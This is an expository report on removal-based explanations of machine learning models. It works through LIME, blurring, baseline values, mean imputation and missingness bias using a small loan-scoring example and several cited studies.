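# How to remove some input features from a model while keeping the others

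## Explaining a prediction by taking inputs away

A removal-based explanation accounts for a machine learning model's output by taking away some of the model's inputs and measuring how the output changes. The inputs, usually called features, might be an applicant's income and employment in a model that scores loan applications, or the pixels of a scan in a model that detects disease. Developers fit such models to large numbers of past cases, and the result is often too complicated for anyone to tell from reading the model why one applicant scored higher than another. The University of Washington lecture slides *Feature importance explanations* (Covert and Lee, 2022) mention an engineer who wants to know why a prediction was wrong and a customer who wants to know why the lender refused the loan.

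Covert and Lee compare removing inputs to probing a doctor's reasoning by covering parts of a scan. If covering one corner changes the diagnosis, that corner mattered. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a doctor can distinguish a covered patch from a dark one and most models can't. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 published methods that work by removing inputs, including SHAP, which splits a prediction into one contribution per feature, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around a single case. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, still describes these two as the most widely used methods for explaining individual predictions after the fact.

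Let $f$ be the model and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ its input, with one entry for each of $d$ features. The set $S \subseteq D = \{1, \dots, d\}$ contains the indices of the features we keep. The model may still use the observed values of these features, written $x_S$. The removed features are $x_R$, where $R$ is the complement of $S$ in $D$. For example, if the features are a patient's age, blood pressure and weight, in that order, then $S = \{1, 3\}$ keeps age and weight and removes blood pressure. $S$ can range from $\varnothing$, which removes every feature, to $D$, which removes none.

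### Subtractive counterfactuals

Psychologists call a thought about how things could have gone otherwise a counterfactual. *A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking* (Huang, Xie and Chen, 2021) describes a standard way to classify counterfactuals by how they change the facts. An additive counterfactual adds something that did not happen, such as a student thinking she would have passed if she had come to the review session. A substitutive counterfactual replaces one thing with another, such as video games with studying. A subtractive counterfactual only removes something, such as when people who had a drink and missed their train think they would have caught it without the drink.

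Covert and colleagues point out that explanation by removal applies subtractive counterfactual reasoning to a model. We ask whether the output would have been different if the model had not been given the feature's value.

In the train example, "without the drink we would have caught it" leaves out what the travellers would have done with the half hour they spent in the bar. Most listeners assume they would have waited on the platform. But if they had gone to the station bookshop, they might still have missed the train, so whether the claim is true depends on how they would have spent that half hour.

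The reasoning is much older than the psychology. John Stuart Mill called it the method of difference in *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive*. To find the effect of a circumstance A, we compare a case in which A, B and C are present with a case in which only B and C are. If the first case produces the effects a, b and c and the second produces only b and c, then a is the effect of A. Mill thought that we reach almost all everyday causal conclusions this way. For example, we know that a gunshot killed a man because he was alive and well immediately before it, and nothing had changed except the wound.

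According to Mill, the comparison shows that A produced the effect, either alone or together with some of the other circumstances. A single comparison therefore does not show whether A would have the same effect under other circumstances. Similarly, a feature's influence on a model often depends on the other features. Mill also insisted that the two cases match in every respect except one. He thought such pairs seldom occur in nature, though an experimenter can usually make one. Even then, he allowed, the effect may come from the means used to make the change rather than the change itself. He expected further experiments to settle most doubts of this kind.

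For some questions no matching pair exists. Mill's example is Iceland spar, a crystal that splits a ray of light in two. The method of difference can't show which of its properties is responsible, because no other substance differs from Iceland spar in only one property.

With a model, the first of these worries, about the means, deserves more weight than Mill gave it. *Module 6*, a textbook chapter on causal reasoning, illustrates his method with a household that breaks out in a rash soon after changing laundry detergent. They wash everything again with the old brand, and the rash goes within a day or two. The chapter describes this as removing the suspected cause and seeing what happens, but the household replaced the new brand with the old one. The conclusion holds only because they already knew the old brand was harmless. If they had switched to a third brand and the rash had persisted,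 they would have learned very little. Anyone who "removes" a feature by writing another value into its place relies on the same kind of background knowledge, and usually has less of it.

Removing an input measures its effect on the model's output, not on the event that the model predicts. If removing an applicant's savings from the input lowers the score, then savings matter to the model. This does not show whether savings cause people to repay their loans, a question that Covert and colleagues set aside as hard to settle from observational data.

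### Changing a feature is a different question

"Counterfactual explanation" has a second, better-known meaning in this field. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people subject to automated decisions which changes would have led to a different outcome. For example, a lender would tell an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and that they would have had the loan with an income of £45,000. More generally, the model returned score $p$ because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned $p'$ if those variables had taken other, stated values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change is as small as possible, which the paper describes with the philosophers' phrase "closest possible world". It adds that several different nearby changes may be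 more useful to the applicant than the single smallest one, since some things about a person are easier to change than others.

In the psychologists' terms, that is a substitutive counterfactual, because it changes the income to £45,000 instead of removing it. The original and changed inputs are both complete, so anyone with access to the model can run it on each and check the claim. The subtractive version would be "if the lender had not known your income", which gives no obvious second input to run.

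Covert and colleagues argue that it takes many statements like the £45,000 one to show how much each feature influences a model, whereas a removal method can condense the results of many subtractions into one number per feature. That seems right, though Wachter and colleagues' approach is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to do next. Finding out how much of a score came from income requires a comparison with income absent, so we first have to decide what "absent" means.

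### Three choices, of which removal is one

Covert and colleagues define a removal-based explanation by three choices:

1. How to remove features from the model.
2. Which output to watch as features come and go. It may be the prediction itself, or the loss (a measure of the prediction's error), for one case or averaged over a dataset.
3. How to summarise the results. There are $2^d$ possible sets of kept features, which for a modest model with 12 features already makes 4,096, and nobody wants to read 4,096 numbers.

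Two old methods show how this works. Occlusion explains one image at a time. It blacks out a region by setting the pixels to zero and records the change in the probability of the class in question:

$$a_i = f(x_1, \dots, x_i, \dots, x_d) - f(x_1, \dots, 0, \dots, x_d).$$

A permutation test gives each feature an overall score for a whole dataset. It shuffles one column of the data, giving each case another case's value of that feature, and records how much the model's average loss rises. As Covert and Lee remark, permutation tests and occlusion look unrelated, because Breiman introduced permutation tests for random forests (large collections of decision trees), while occlusion came from work on image networks. Both methods summarize the results in the same way, but they differ in the other two of the three choices.

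| Method | How it removes a feature | Output watched | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | sets it to zero | one prediction | remove each feature in turn |
| Permutation test | draws a value from the data | loss over the dataset | remove each feature in turn |
| LIME, for images | sets it to a default, such as grey | one prediction | fit an additive model |
| KernelSHAP | averages over values from the data | one prediction | Shapley value |

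The three choices are independent, so they can be mixed freely. Covert and colleagues combined them in their experiments to produce 80 methods, 68 of them new. They also found groups of existing methods that differ in only one choice. SHAP, its two practical versions KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, and two earlier methods called IME and QII all analyse the model's prediction and summarise the results with the Shapley value, but they remove features differently. If two of these methods give different results, and sampling error isn't the cause, the difference comes from how they remove features. This report is about that choice and discusses the other two only where they bear on it.

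The Shapley value does need a definition, because so many of the methods use it. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Let $v(S)$ be the watched output when the model keeps only the features in $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

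The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orderings of the $d$ features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average effect of adding feature $i$ over all orderings, and the values for all features sum to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) restates Shapley's result that no other division satisfies all four of these fairness conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who contributes nothing gets nothing, and a player's share in a sum of games is the sum of its shares in the separate games.

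That uniqueness result can seem more reassuring than it is, because it holds for a given $v$, and defining $v$ requires first deciding how to remove features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this decision "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based explanation, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the available definitions are not interchangeable.

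### A lender with two features

One example, small enough to work by hand, illustrates all the rules that follow. A lender's model uses two yes/no features: $x_1$ is 1 if the applicant has a steady job, and $x_2$ is 1 if the applicant has savings. The model outputs a score between 0 and 1, which can be read as the estimated chance that the applicant repays.

| Steady job ($x_1$) | Savings ($x_2$) | Share of applicants | Output $f(x_1, x_2)$ |
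|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The two features tend to go together. Among applicants, 70 per cent have a steady job, 70 per cent have savings, and 60 per cent have both. If the two were unrelated, 49 per cent would have both. The features also interact in the model. Savings raise the score by 0.4 for someone with a steady job and by 0.2 for someone without one.

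The applicant has both, so $x = (1, 1)$ and her score is 0.9. Suppose the lender approves any score of 0.4 or more. The third row then gives a counterfactual explanation in the style of Wachter and colleagues: without the steady job, her score would have been 0.3 and the lender would have refused her.

Now try to find how much her savings contributed. With two features the Shapley formula shrinks to

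$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{2\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})\bigr].$$

It requires four numbers, but the table gives only one, $v(\{1,2\}) = 0.9$. To find $v(\{1\})$, the simplest of the missing three, we need to know what $f$ outputs when we keep $x_1 = 1$ and remove $x_2$.

Neither of the first two rows gives the applicant's score with the savings input removed. The first row uses the savings value we meant to remove. The second row's 0.5 is the score of an applicant who has a steady job and is known to have no savings, which counts against her. No row covers an applicant whose savings are unknown, because $f$ can't run without a value for $x_2$. We could take a weighted average of the two rows, but the column of shares can supply more than one set of weights.

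## What removal requires, and why that does not settle the answer

Most machine learning models, like the lender's, need a value for every feature, as Lin, Covert and Lee note in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023). Such a model is defined only for complete lists of $d$ values, so it has no output for a list with a value missing.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so leaving one term out of the sum gives the same output as setting that feature to zero. If the feature is a patient's body weight, we have computed the prediction for a patient who weighs nothing. In the lender's model, zero means no savings, and the output is 0.5. In an image, zero usually means black, but this depends on how the image was prepared. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019)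 uses networks for which zero is grey, because the preparation subtracts the average colour of the training images. A language model accepts a sentence with a word deleted, but the shorter sentence is an ordinary input with its own meaning.

### Two conditions

Covert and colleagues start from what the result of removing features ought to look like. They replace $f$ with a function $F$ that takes two arguments, an input $x$ and a set $S$ of features to keep. They call $F$ a subset function if its output depends only on the kept features:

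$$F(x, S) = F(x', S) \quad \text{whenever } x_S = x'_S.$$

Removing features requires invariance, which means that the output can't depend on the removed features' values. If we keep only the job feature, two applicants who both have steady jobs must get the same output, whatever their savings. We can therefore write the output as $F(x_S)$, where $S$ is the set of kept features. When $S$ is empty, no features are kept, so $F(x_\varnothing)$ must be the same number for everybody.

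A subset function is a subset extension of $f$ if it also agrees with $f$ when we keep everything:

$$F(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

Without this second condition, $v(D)$ might not be the score that the applicant actually received, and the explanation would be about the wrong number.

Both conditions are hard to object to. The trouble is that they say almost nothing about the cases we care about, in which we keep some features and remove others. To see this, take every set $S$ that leaves out at least one feature, and for each one choose any function $g_S$ of the kept values. Then define

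$$F(x, S) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } S = D, \\ g_S(x_S) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If $x_S = x'_S$, then $g_S$ has the same output for both inputs, so invariance holds. If $S = D$, then $x$ and $x'$ are the same input. The first line guarantees that $F$ extends $f$. We never restricted $g_S$, so any choice works.

For the lender, $F$ consists of nine numbers: four for complete inputs, two for the job alone, two for savings alone and one for no features at all. The model fixes the first four and leaves the other five free. With $d$ yes/no features, each feature is yes, no or removed, so $F$ consists of $3^d$ numbers, and $f$ fixes $2^d$ of them. With 12 features, $f$ fixes 4,096 of the 531,441 numbers, or less than 1 per cent.

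So for "keep $x_1 = 1$" we may choose 0.5, 0.9, 0 or any other value, and the choice can change the explanation. Suppose one analyst sets $v(\varnothing) = 0$, $v(\{1\}) = 0.9$ and $v(\{2\}) = 0$. Under the Shapley formula, the applicant's job then gets 0.9 and her savings get 0. If a second analyst swaps $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$, her savings get 0.9 and her job gets 0. Both analysts used the same model, applicant and formula, and both satisfied both conditions.

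Nobody would choose those numbers in practice, but real methods do use the freedom to choose outputs for smaller feature sets. Covert and colleagues describe the original version of IME, which trains a separate model for each set of features. Together, these models form a subset extension of the model trained on all the features, but the outputs for smaller sets come from other models, which might have learned quite different patterns in the data. That may be fine for measuring how useful a feature is for the task, but it is a strange way to find out what one particular model does with the feature.

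### LIME for tables swaps the value

The conditions do rule out some removal rules. Covert and colleagues found that two of the rules in their survey violate invariance, and both belong to well-known methods.

LIME's documentation describes how the software makes up inputs for its linear fit when the data come in a table. For a categorical feature, such as whether someone has savings, LIME draws a value according to how often each value occurs in the training data. It then records a 1 if the draw matches the value of the person whose prediction we are explaining, and a 0 if it doesn't. The linear model's only inputs are these ones and zeros.

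Continuous features such as income need an extra step, which *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes. By default, LIME divides each feature's range into four bins that each hold a quarter of the training data. For each made-up input, it picks a bin at random, draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges, and records a 1 if that bin contains the original value. Made-up inputs with more matches get more weight in the linear fit.

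Garreau and von Luxburg also give reasons for this design. Bins make the result easier to read, because "a low income counted against you" is more informative than "income mattered". The sampling is meant to imitate the training data, which may not be available to the person running LIME. It imitates each feature separately, though, so it can produce combinations that hardly ever occur. According to *LIME and Sampling*, a textbook chapter, the original idea was to stay as close as possible to the real distribution of the data, but the R and Python versions took a different approach.

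At no point does LIME set out to remove a feature. A feature counts as removed when the draw happens to come out different, which means that the value in its place is never the applicant's own. Covert and colleagues express this by saying that LIME draws a removed discrete feature from $p(X_i \mid X_i \neq x_i)$. With a yes/no feature there is only one other value to draw, so removing the feature reverses it. The lender's four kinds of applicant then get these results:

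| Applicant | Keep both | Keep only the job feature | Keep nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job, savings | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Job, no savings | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| No job, savings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| No job, no savings | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Under invariance, the first two applicants would have the same number in the third column, since both have jobs and we meant to remove everything else. Instead they get 0.5 and 0.9, and the difference comes entirely from the removed value. In the last column, where we remove everything, all applicants should have the same number. But the applicant with neither a job nor savings gets 0.9 there, the best score available.

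This also changes the size of the effects. Any true subset extension assigns one number $c$ to "has a job, savings removed". Savings then contribute $0.9 - c$ for the first applicant and $0.5 - c$ for the second, and these differ by 0.4 whatever $c$ is. LIME's rule makes the contributions $+0.4$ and $-0.4$, which differ by 0.8.

There is a general formula for this when we remove one discrete feature. Let $p$ be the share of training cases with the applicant's value, and let $m$ be the average output when we draw the feature from all the training values, hers included. LIME leaves her value out of the average, so its average is $(m - p f(x))/(1 - p)$, and the change in output is

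$$f(x) - \frac{m - p f(x)}{1 - p} = \frac{f(x) - m}{1 - p}.$$

Leaving out her own value multiplies the effect by $1/(1-p)$, and $p$ depends on the value we were trying to remove. The factor is about 3.3 for an applicant with savings, where $p$ is 0.7, and about 1.4 for one without. The problem shrinks when a feature has many values and none of them is common.

With continuous features, LIME's default also fails the other condition, agreement with $f$ when we keep all the features. Covert and colleagues write that LIME's rule meets this condition, but it does so only for discrete features. The procedure that Garreau and von Luxburg describe counts a continuous feature as kept if the new value falls in the same bin as the original. If the bin runs from £25,000 to £35,000, an applicant who earns £30,000 may enter the model with a "kept" income of £27,000. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that,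 with enough samples, the explanation depends only on which bins the input falls into. A small change in income therefore has no effect on the explanation unless it crosses a bin boundary, in which case the explanation can change completely.

LIME can still be useful, and it passes some basic checks that a method could easily fail. Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that when $f$ is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and that a feature the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. LIME measures how the output changes when a feature takes a different value, which the psychologists call a substitutive counterfactual. "Having savings helped you, compared with not having them" is a good explanation, but it doesn't tell you what the model would have output without information about your savings.

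### Blurring leaves the large shapes

The other rule that fails invariance is blurring, and this one was meant to delete part of the input. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) look for the smallest region of an image whose deletion makes the network's score for the correct class drop sharply. They note that they must first define deletion, and they consider filling the region with a constant colour or random noise, or blurring it.

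They prefer blurring for two reasons. First, they want the edited image to resemble something a camera could produce, as an out-of-focus photograph does. Second, they worry that a search for whatever lowers the score may find a pattern that makes the network err instead of a region the network relies on, and sharp edges between colours make such patterns easier to create. In one of their examples, with a constant colour as the filling, the search put sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky and left the pole it should have deleted.

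Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, turn the search around. They fix the area to keep, say 10 per cent of the image, and look for the region of that size that gives the highest score when they blur the rest. A mask $m$ assigns each pixel $u$ a number from 0 (remove) to 1 (keep), and the new value of the pixel is a weighted average of the old values $x(v)$ around it:

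$$\tilde{x}(u) = \frac{\sum_v e^{-\|u - v\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}\, x(v)}{\sum_v e^{-\|u - v\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}}, \qquad \sigma = \sigma_{\max}\,(1 - m(u)).$$

Here $\sigma$ sets how far the averaging reaches. Where the mask is 1, $\sigma$ is zero and the pixel is unchanged, so blurring satisfies the extension condition. Where the mask is 0, the pixel becomes an average over its neighbourhood, and in the middle of a large removed region that neighbourhood consists of removed pixels. Two images that match outside the region but differ inside it will still differ after blurring.

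How much of a feature survives blurring depends on its size. After a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels, stripes that repeat every $\lambda$ pixels keep a fraction $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$ of their contrast. Fong and Vedaldi use a maximum $\sigma$ of 10 pixels. At that setting, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels lose more than 99 per cent of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every 100 pixels keep 82 per cent. Blurring a bird removes the texture of its feathers but leaves its blurry shape. Covert and colleagues give mountains as an example of something too large for blurring to remove.

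Agarwal and Nguyen measured how well networks can still recognise images after blurring. They used a second network to outline the bird in each of 1,000 photographs, then blurred or greyed out everything inside the outline. A standard classifier named 92.3 per cent of the original photographs correctly, 26.4 per cent with the bird blurred, and 13.3 per cent with the bird greyed out. They also blurred the whole of 2,000 images, at the same strength as Fong and Vedaldi. The average confidence in the correct class was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In our terms, this is the output with no features kept, which ought to be the same for every image.

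Blurring accounts for only part of the 26.4 per cent. The background also helps (a bird on open water is probably not a woodpecker), and so does the outline. A grey patch has the same colour whatever was under it, so it satisfies invariance for any fixed region. But here the region was the exact shape of the bird, and a classifier can recognise a silhouette. Invariance is a condition on $F$ for a given $S$, so it can't stop information from leaking in when the choice of $S$ depends on the pixels being removed. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the removal worked, either. Filling the outline with random noise brought accuracy down to 4.4 per cent even though the bird's shape was still visible, so the noise may have been confusing the classifier as well as hiding the bird.

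Fong and Vedaldi have some evidence that the regions they find do not depend on blurring. They found masks for 5,000 images by blurring, simplified the masks, and then filled the same regions with a constant colour or with noise. The scores dropped quickly in each case. This is good evidence that the regions matter, but weaker evidence that nothing else does, since the search would have missed a large shape that survives blurring.

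One could also defend blurring as a method meant to remove only detail. If we treat the fine detail and the coarse shape of each region as separate features, blurring deletes the first and keeps the second, and the explanation shows where the network relies on detail. I think this is the most accurate reading of these methods, but the pictures suggest a different one. In their opening figure, Fong and colleagues black out the removed regions for clarity, and they note in the caption that the network actually receives blurred ones. Anyone who skips the caption will think the network recognised a mousetrap from a small patch surrounded by black.

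### What is still missing

If the two conditions allow almost anything, we need some other way to get from $f$ to the missing numbers. One way is to fill the gap with replacement values and run the model as usual. Lin and colleagues write three common rules of this kind as a single formula:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{x_R \sim q}\,[f(x_S, x_R)].$$

Here $q$ is a probability distribution over values for the removed features, and $F$ is the average output when we draw the replacements from $q$. The distribution may put all its weight on one value or spread it over many, and it may depend on the kept values $x_S$. Both conditions hold as long as $q$ does not depend on the removed values. LIME's rule for tables breaks this requirement because its $q$ excludes the removed value, and blurring breaks it because its $q$ puts all its weight on a blurred copy of that value.

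The formula narrows things down a good deal. If $q$ gives savings a probability $t$, then for an applicant with a steady job

$$F(x_1 = 1) = 0.9\,t + 0.5\,(1 - t),$$

so the answer now has to lie between 0.5 and 0.9. It could still be anywhere in that range, and nothing inside the model can tell us what $t$ should be. It has to come from somewhere else, such as a convention about which value is neutral, or the data, which is where Covert and colleagues look when they ask that $F$ be consistent with a probability distribution over the features.

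The other way is to use a model that accepts missing features. Covert and colleagues give the example of INVASE, a method that hides features during training by setting them to zero. Unlike an ordinary model, a model trained this way can treat a zero as "not given" rather than as the value zero. But this requires training the model with hidden features, so a lender whose model is already in use would have to train a second model and use its outputs to explain the first.

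## Replacing removed features with a fixed value

The simplest way to fill the gap is to pick one complete input $r$ in advance and copy the missing values from it:

$$F(x_S) = f(x_S, r_R).$$

The input $r$ is called the baseline, and its entries are baseline values. The distribution $q$ puts all its weight on the single point $r_R$, which doesn't depend on the values we remove. Both conditions therefore hold for every $r$, so they don't help us choose one.

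The applicant with a steady job and savings has a score of 0.9. If we remove her savings by replacing them with a baseline value of 0, the model outputs $f(1, 0) = 0.5$, so her savings seem to be worth 0.4. But we could just as well use the most common value, which is 1 because most applicants have savings. The output then stays at 0.9, and removing her savings appears to have no effect. The mean, 0.7, lies between these two values, but no applicant has that savings value and the lender's table has no row for it, so we can't run the model on it.

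What the model outputs at 0.7 depends on how it works inside. The formula $f = 0.1 + 0.4x_1 + 0.2x_2 + 0.2x_1x_2$ reproduces all four rows of the table, and it outputs 0.78. A decision tree that only asks whether each feature is above 0.5 also reproduces all four rows, and it outputs 0.9. The two models treat every real applicant identically, yet they can lead to different explanations:

| Baseline (job, savings) | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | Job's Shapley value | Savings' Shapley value |
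|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| (1, 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.7), formula | 0.618 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.171 | 0.111 |
| (0.7, 0.7), tree | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

### Baselines in common use

Occlusion, RISE and CXPlain, three of the methods that Covert and colleagues surveyed, set removed features to zero. RISE blanks out many random combinations of regions and scores each pixel by the model's average output when that pixel was kept. CXPlain removes one feature at a time, as occlusion does, but records the change in the prediction's error.

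The meaning of zero depends on a feature's units. Zero degrees Celsius is the freezing point of water, and zero degrees Fahrenheit is much colder. If we rewrite a model to take temperatures in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, its predictions stay the same, but explanations that replace removed features with zero change. If the developers subtract each feature's mean before training, as with the image networks whose zero is grey, setting a feature to zero replaces it with its mean.

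Other methods let the user choose the default, including LIME for images and the Masking Model, which splits an image into a part that matters for the prediction and a part that doesn't. With text, the default is usually a placeholder. It is common to replace each removed word with a special mask token, as Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, a study of 50 open-source language models.

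Minimal image representation (MIR) extends the values of neighbouring pixels into the removed region. It edits the differences between adjacent pixels instead of the pixels themselves, and where the differences are zero, the colour at the region's edge continues inwards. The replacement is a function of the kept pixels, $r_R(x_S)$, which invariance allows, and it doesn't leave a hard-edged grey square in the picture. However, if we remove a patch of sky surrounded by more sky, MIR fills the region with sky again.

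### No credit at the baseline

A feature that already has its baseline value always gets zero attribution. If $x_i = r_i$, the model receives the same input whether we keep feature $i$ or remove it, so $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$. Every bracketed difference in the Shapley formula is then zero, so $\phi_i = 0$. This is true for any model, even one that ignores every feature except $i$.

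An applicant with no steady job and no savings gets a score of 0.1, and the lender refuses her. With a baseline of zero, removing her features changes nothing, so her job status and her savings both get 0, as if neither of the lender's two features had contributed to the refusal. With a baseline of (1, 1), the same formula gives $-0.5$ for the job and $-0.3$ for savings, which is much closer to what she would want to know.

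The same thing happens in images. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) remove patches of brain scans by blacking them out, and mention that some patches are already black. Those patches can't get any credit, although a dark area of a scan can be as informative as a bright one.

A defender of baselines can reply that zero is the right importance score here, because we asked why the applicant got this result and not the result for $r$, and a feature on which she and $r$ agree can't explain the difference. I think this reply works whenever we chose $r$ for a reason. If a feature is the dose of a drug, a value of zero means no treatment, and we probably want to compare with no treatment. A lender could compare each refused applicant with a typical approved one. A baseline then has a clearer meaning than any average, because we can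 look at $r$ and judge whether it is a sensible comparison. The reply is much weaker when $r$ is zero only because that was the software's default, and the reader takes an importance score of zero to mean that the feature doesn't matter.

Baselines also take little compute, since each set of kept features requires only one run of the model, whereas averaging over 100 replacement values requires 100. They require no training data and no estimate of how the features relate to each other. Because the replacement involves no random sampling, two analysts who use the same $r$ get the same $F$.

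### When the mean is a good stand-in

People often replace a removed feature with its mean, hoping it represents "no information". If we don't know an applicant's savings, a reasonable prediction is the model's average output over the savings she might have, given what we do know about her. The model's output at the mean savings equals that average under two assumptions.

Suppose first that $f$ is linear, with $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

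$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i x_i + \sum_{j \in R} w_j\, \mathbb{E}[X_j \mid X_S = x_S].$$

Suppose also that the features are independent. Then the kept features carry no information about the removed ones, so $\mathbb{E}[X_j \mid X_S = x_S]$ equals the overall mean $\mu_j$. The right-hand side becomes $f(x_S, \mu_R)$, which is the prediction with the removed features set to their means.

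The lender's features are not independent. The mean of the savings feature is 0.7 among all applicants but about 0.86 among those with steady jobs, since six in seven of them have savings. If we keep the job feature and set savings to 0.7, we ignore this dependence.

The error can be worse when the model is not linear. For example, a model of health risk might depend on blood pressure, with both very low and very high values being dangerous. If the risk is $z^2$, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean, then the risk at the mean is 0, but the average risk over all patients is 1. Replacing an unknown blood pressure with the mean therefore treats the patient as if her blood pressure were perfect. More generally, when we remove one feature from a smooth model and that feature is independent of the others, the average output exceeds the output at the mean by roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}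 f''(\mu)\,\sigma^2$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the feature's mean and variance. The error is small if the model is nearly linear over the range of values that occur.

The difference between the output with fixed values and the average output is sometimes small even when the model is not linear and the features are not independent. With the lender's formula, setting both features to 0.7 gives 0.618, and the average score over all applicants is 0.64. There is less reason to expect a small difference with images, because modern image networks are far from linear, neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent, and the average of thousands of photographs is a grey blur that resembles none of them.

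### How far the baseline changes explanations

Researchers noticed early on that explanations depend on the baseline. Some of the evidence comes from integrated gradients, a method that moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(r + t(x - r)\bigr)\,dt.$$

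Because this method multiplies by $x_i - r_i$, it also gives zero importance to any feature whose value equals its replacement. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) report in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found the method's image maps to be quite sensitive to the baseline colour. Sridhar and colleagues cite the 2020 study and a 2021 paper by Haug and colleagues as evidence that importance scores can vary drastically with the replacement.

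Jain and colleagues measured how much the baseline colour affects LIME's explanations. They used LIME to explain the predictions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with eight baseline colours. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the lists of regions that LIME ranked highest under each colour. They measured overlap as the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The lists overlapped barely more than random lists would, so a user who switched from grey to blue could get a largely different explanation of the same prediction.

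The blind spot can't explain that much disagreement, because few patches of a photograph match the baseline colour exactly. Jain and colleagues traced the disagreement to how the network reacts to the patches filled with that colour.

### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues call this reaction missingness bias. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides small filters across the whole image, so every pixel needs a value, and the filters respond to whatever fills a removed region. In one example, the network correctly labelled a photograph of a flatworm, but when the researchers blacked out square patches of it, the label changed to crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling. The label was wrong whether the removed patches were the most important, the least important or randomly chosen. The network had apparently classified the grid of black squares, which looks a bit like a crossword,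 instead of the worm.

They found the same pattern across ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they blacked out half of each image at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Even when they removed the least relevant patches first, the predictions changed quickly. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new labels were far from the original ones in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

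Sridhar and colleagues express the bias as a single number. Let $\pi_c$ be the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and let $\pi'_c$ be the share after we remove features at random. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_c \pi'_c \log \frac{\pi'_c}{\pi_c}.$$

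The KL divergence between the class proportions predicted after and before removal is zero when the proportions match, and it grows as more predictions fall in classes that were rare before. Jain and colleagues tracked the entropy of the predicted classes, which is highest when the model predicts every class equally often. If the original predictions are spread evenly over $m$ classes, the KL divergence is $\log m$ minus the entropy, so each measure can be computed from the other.

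Suppose the lender's two classes are "approve" (a score of 0.4 or more) and "refuse". With complete information, the lender approves 70 per cent of applicants and refuses 30 per cent. If we replace the job feature with a baseline of 0 for every applicant, the model outputs 0.3 for those with savings and 0.1 for the rest, so the lender refuses them all. The bias is $\log(1/0.3) \approx 1.20$.

But a rule can have a positive bias even when it removes features correctly, and this matters most when few features are left. If we remove every feature, for example, any rule that satisfies invariance gives everyone the same output and therefore the same decision. The smallest bias it can have is $\log(1/0.7) \approx 0.36$, which it reaches by approving everyone.

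The same difficulty arises in a medical example from Sridhar and colleagues, where a network that recognises tumours in brain scans increasingly predicts "healthy" as they black out patches. If the black patches cover the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable answer. But the shift persists when they avoid the central patches, where tumours usually are, and in one scan the prediction flips to "healthy" with the tumour in plain view. These two results are stronger evidence of a fault.

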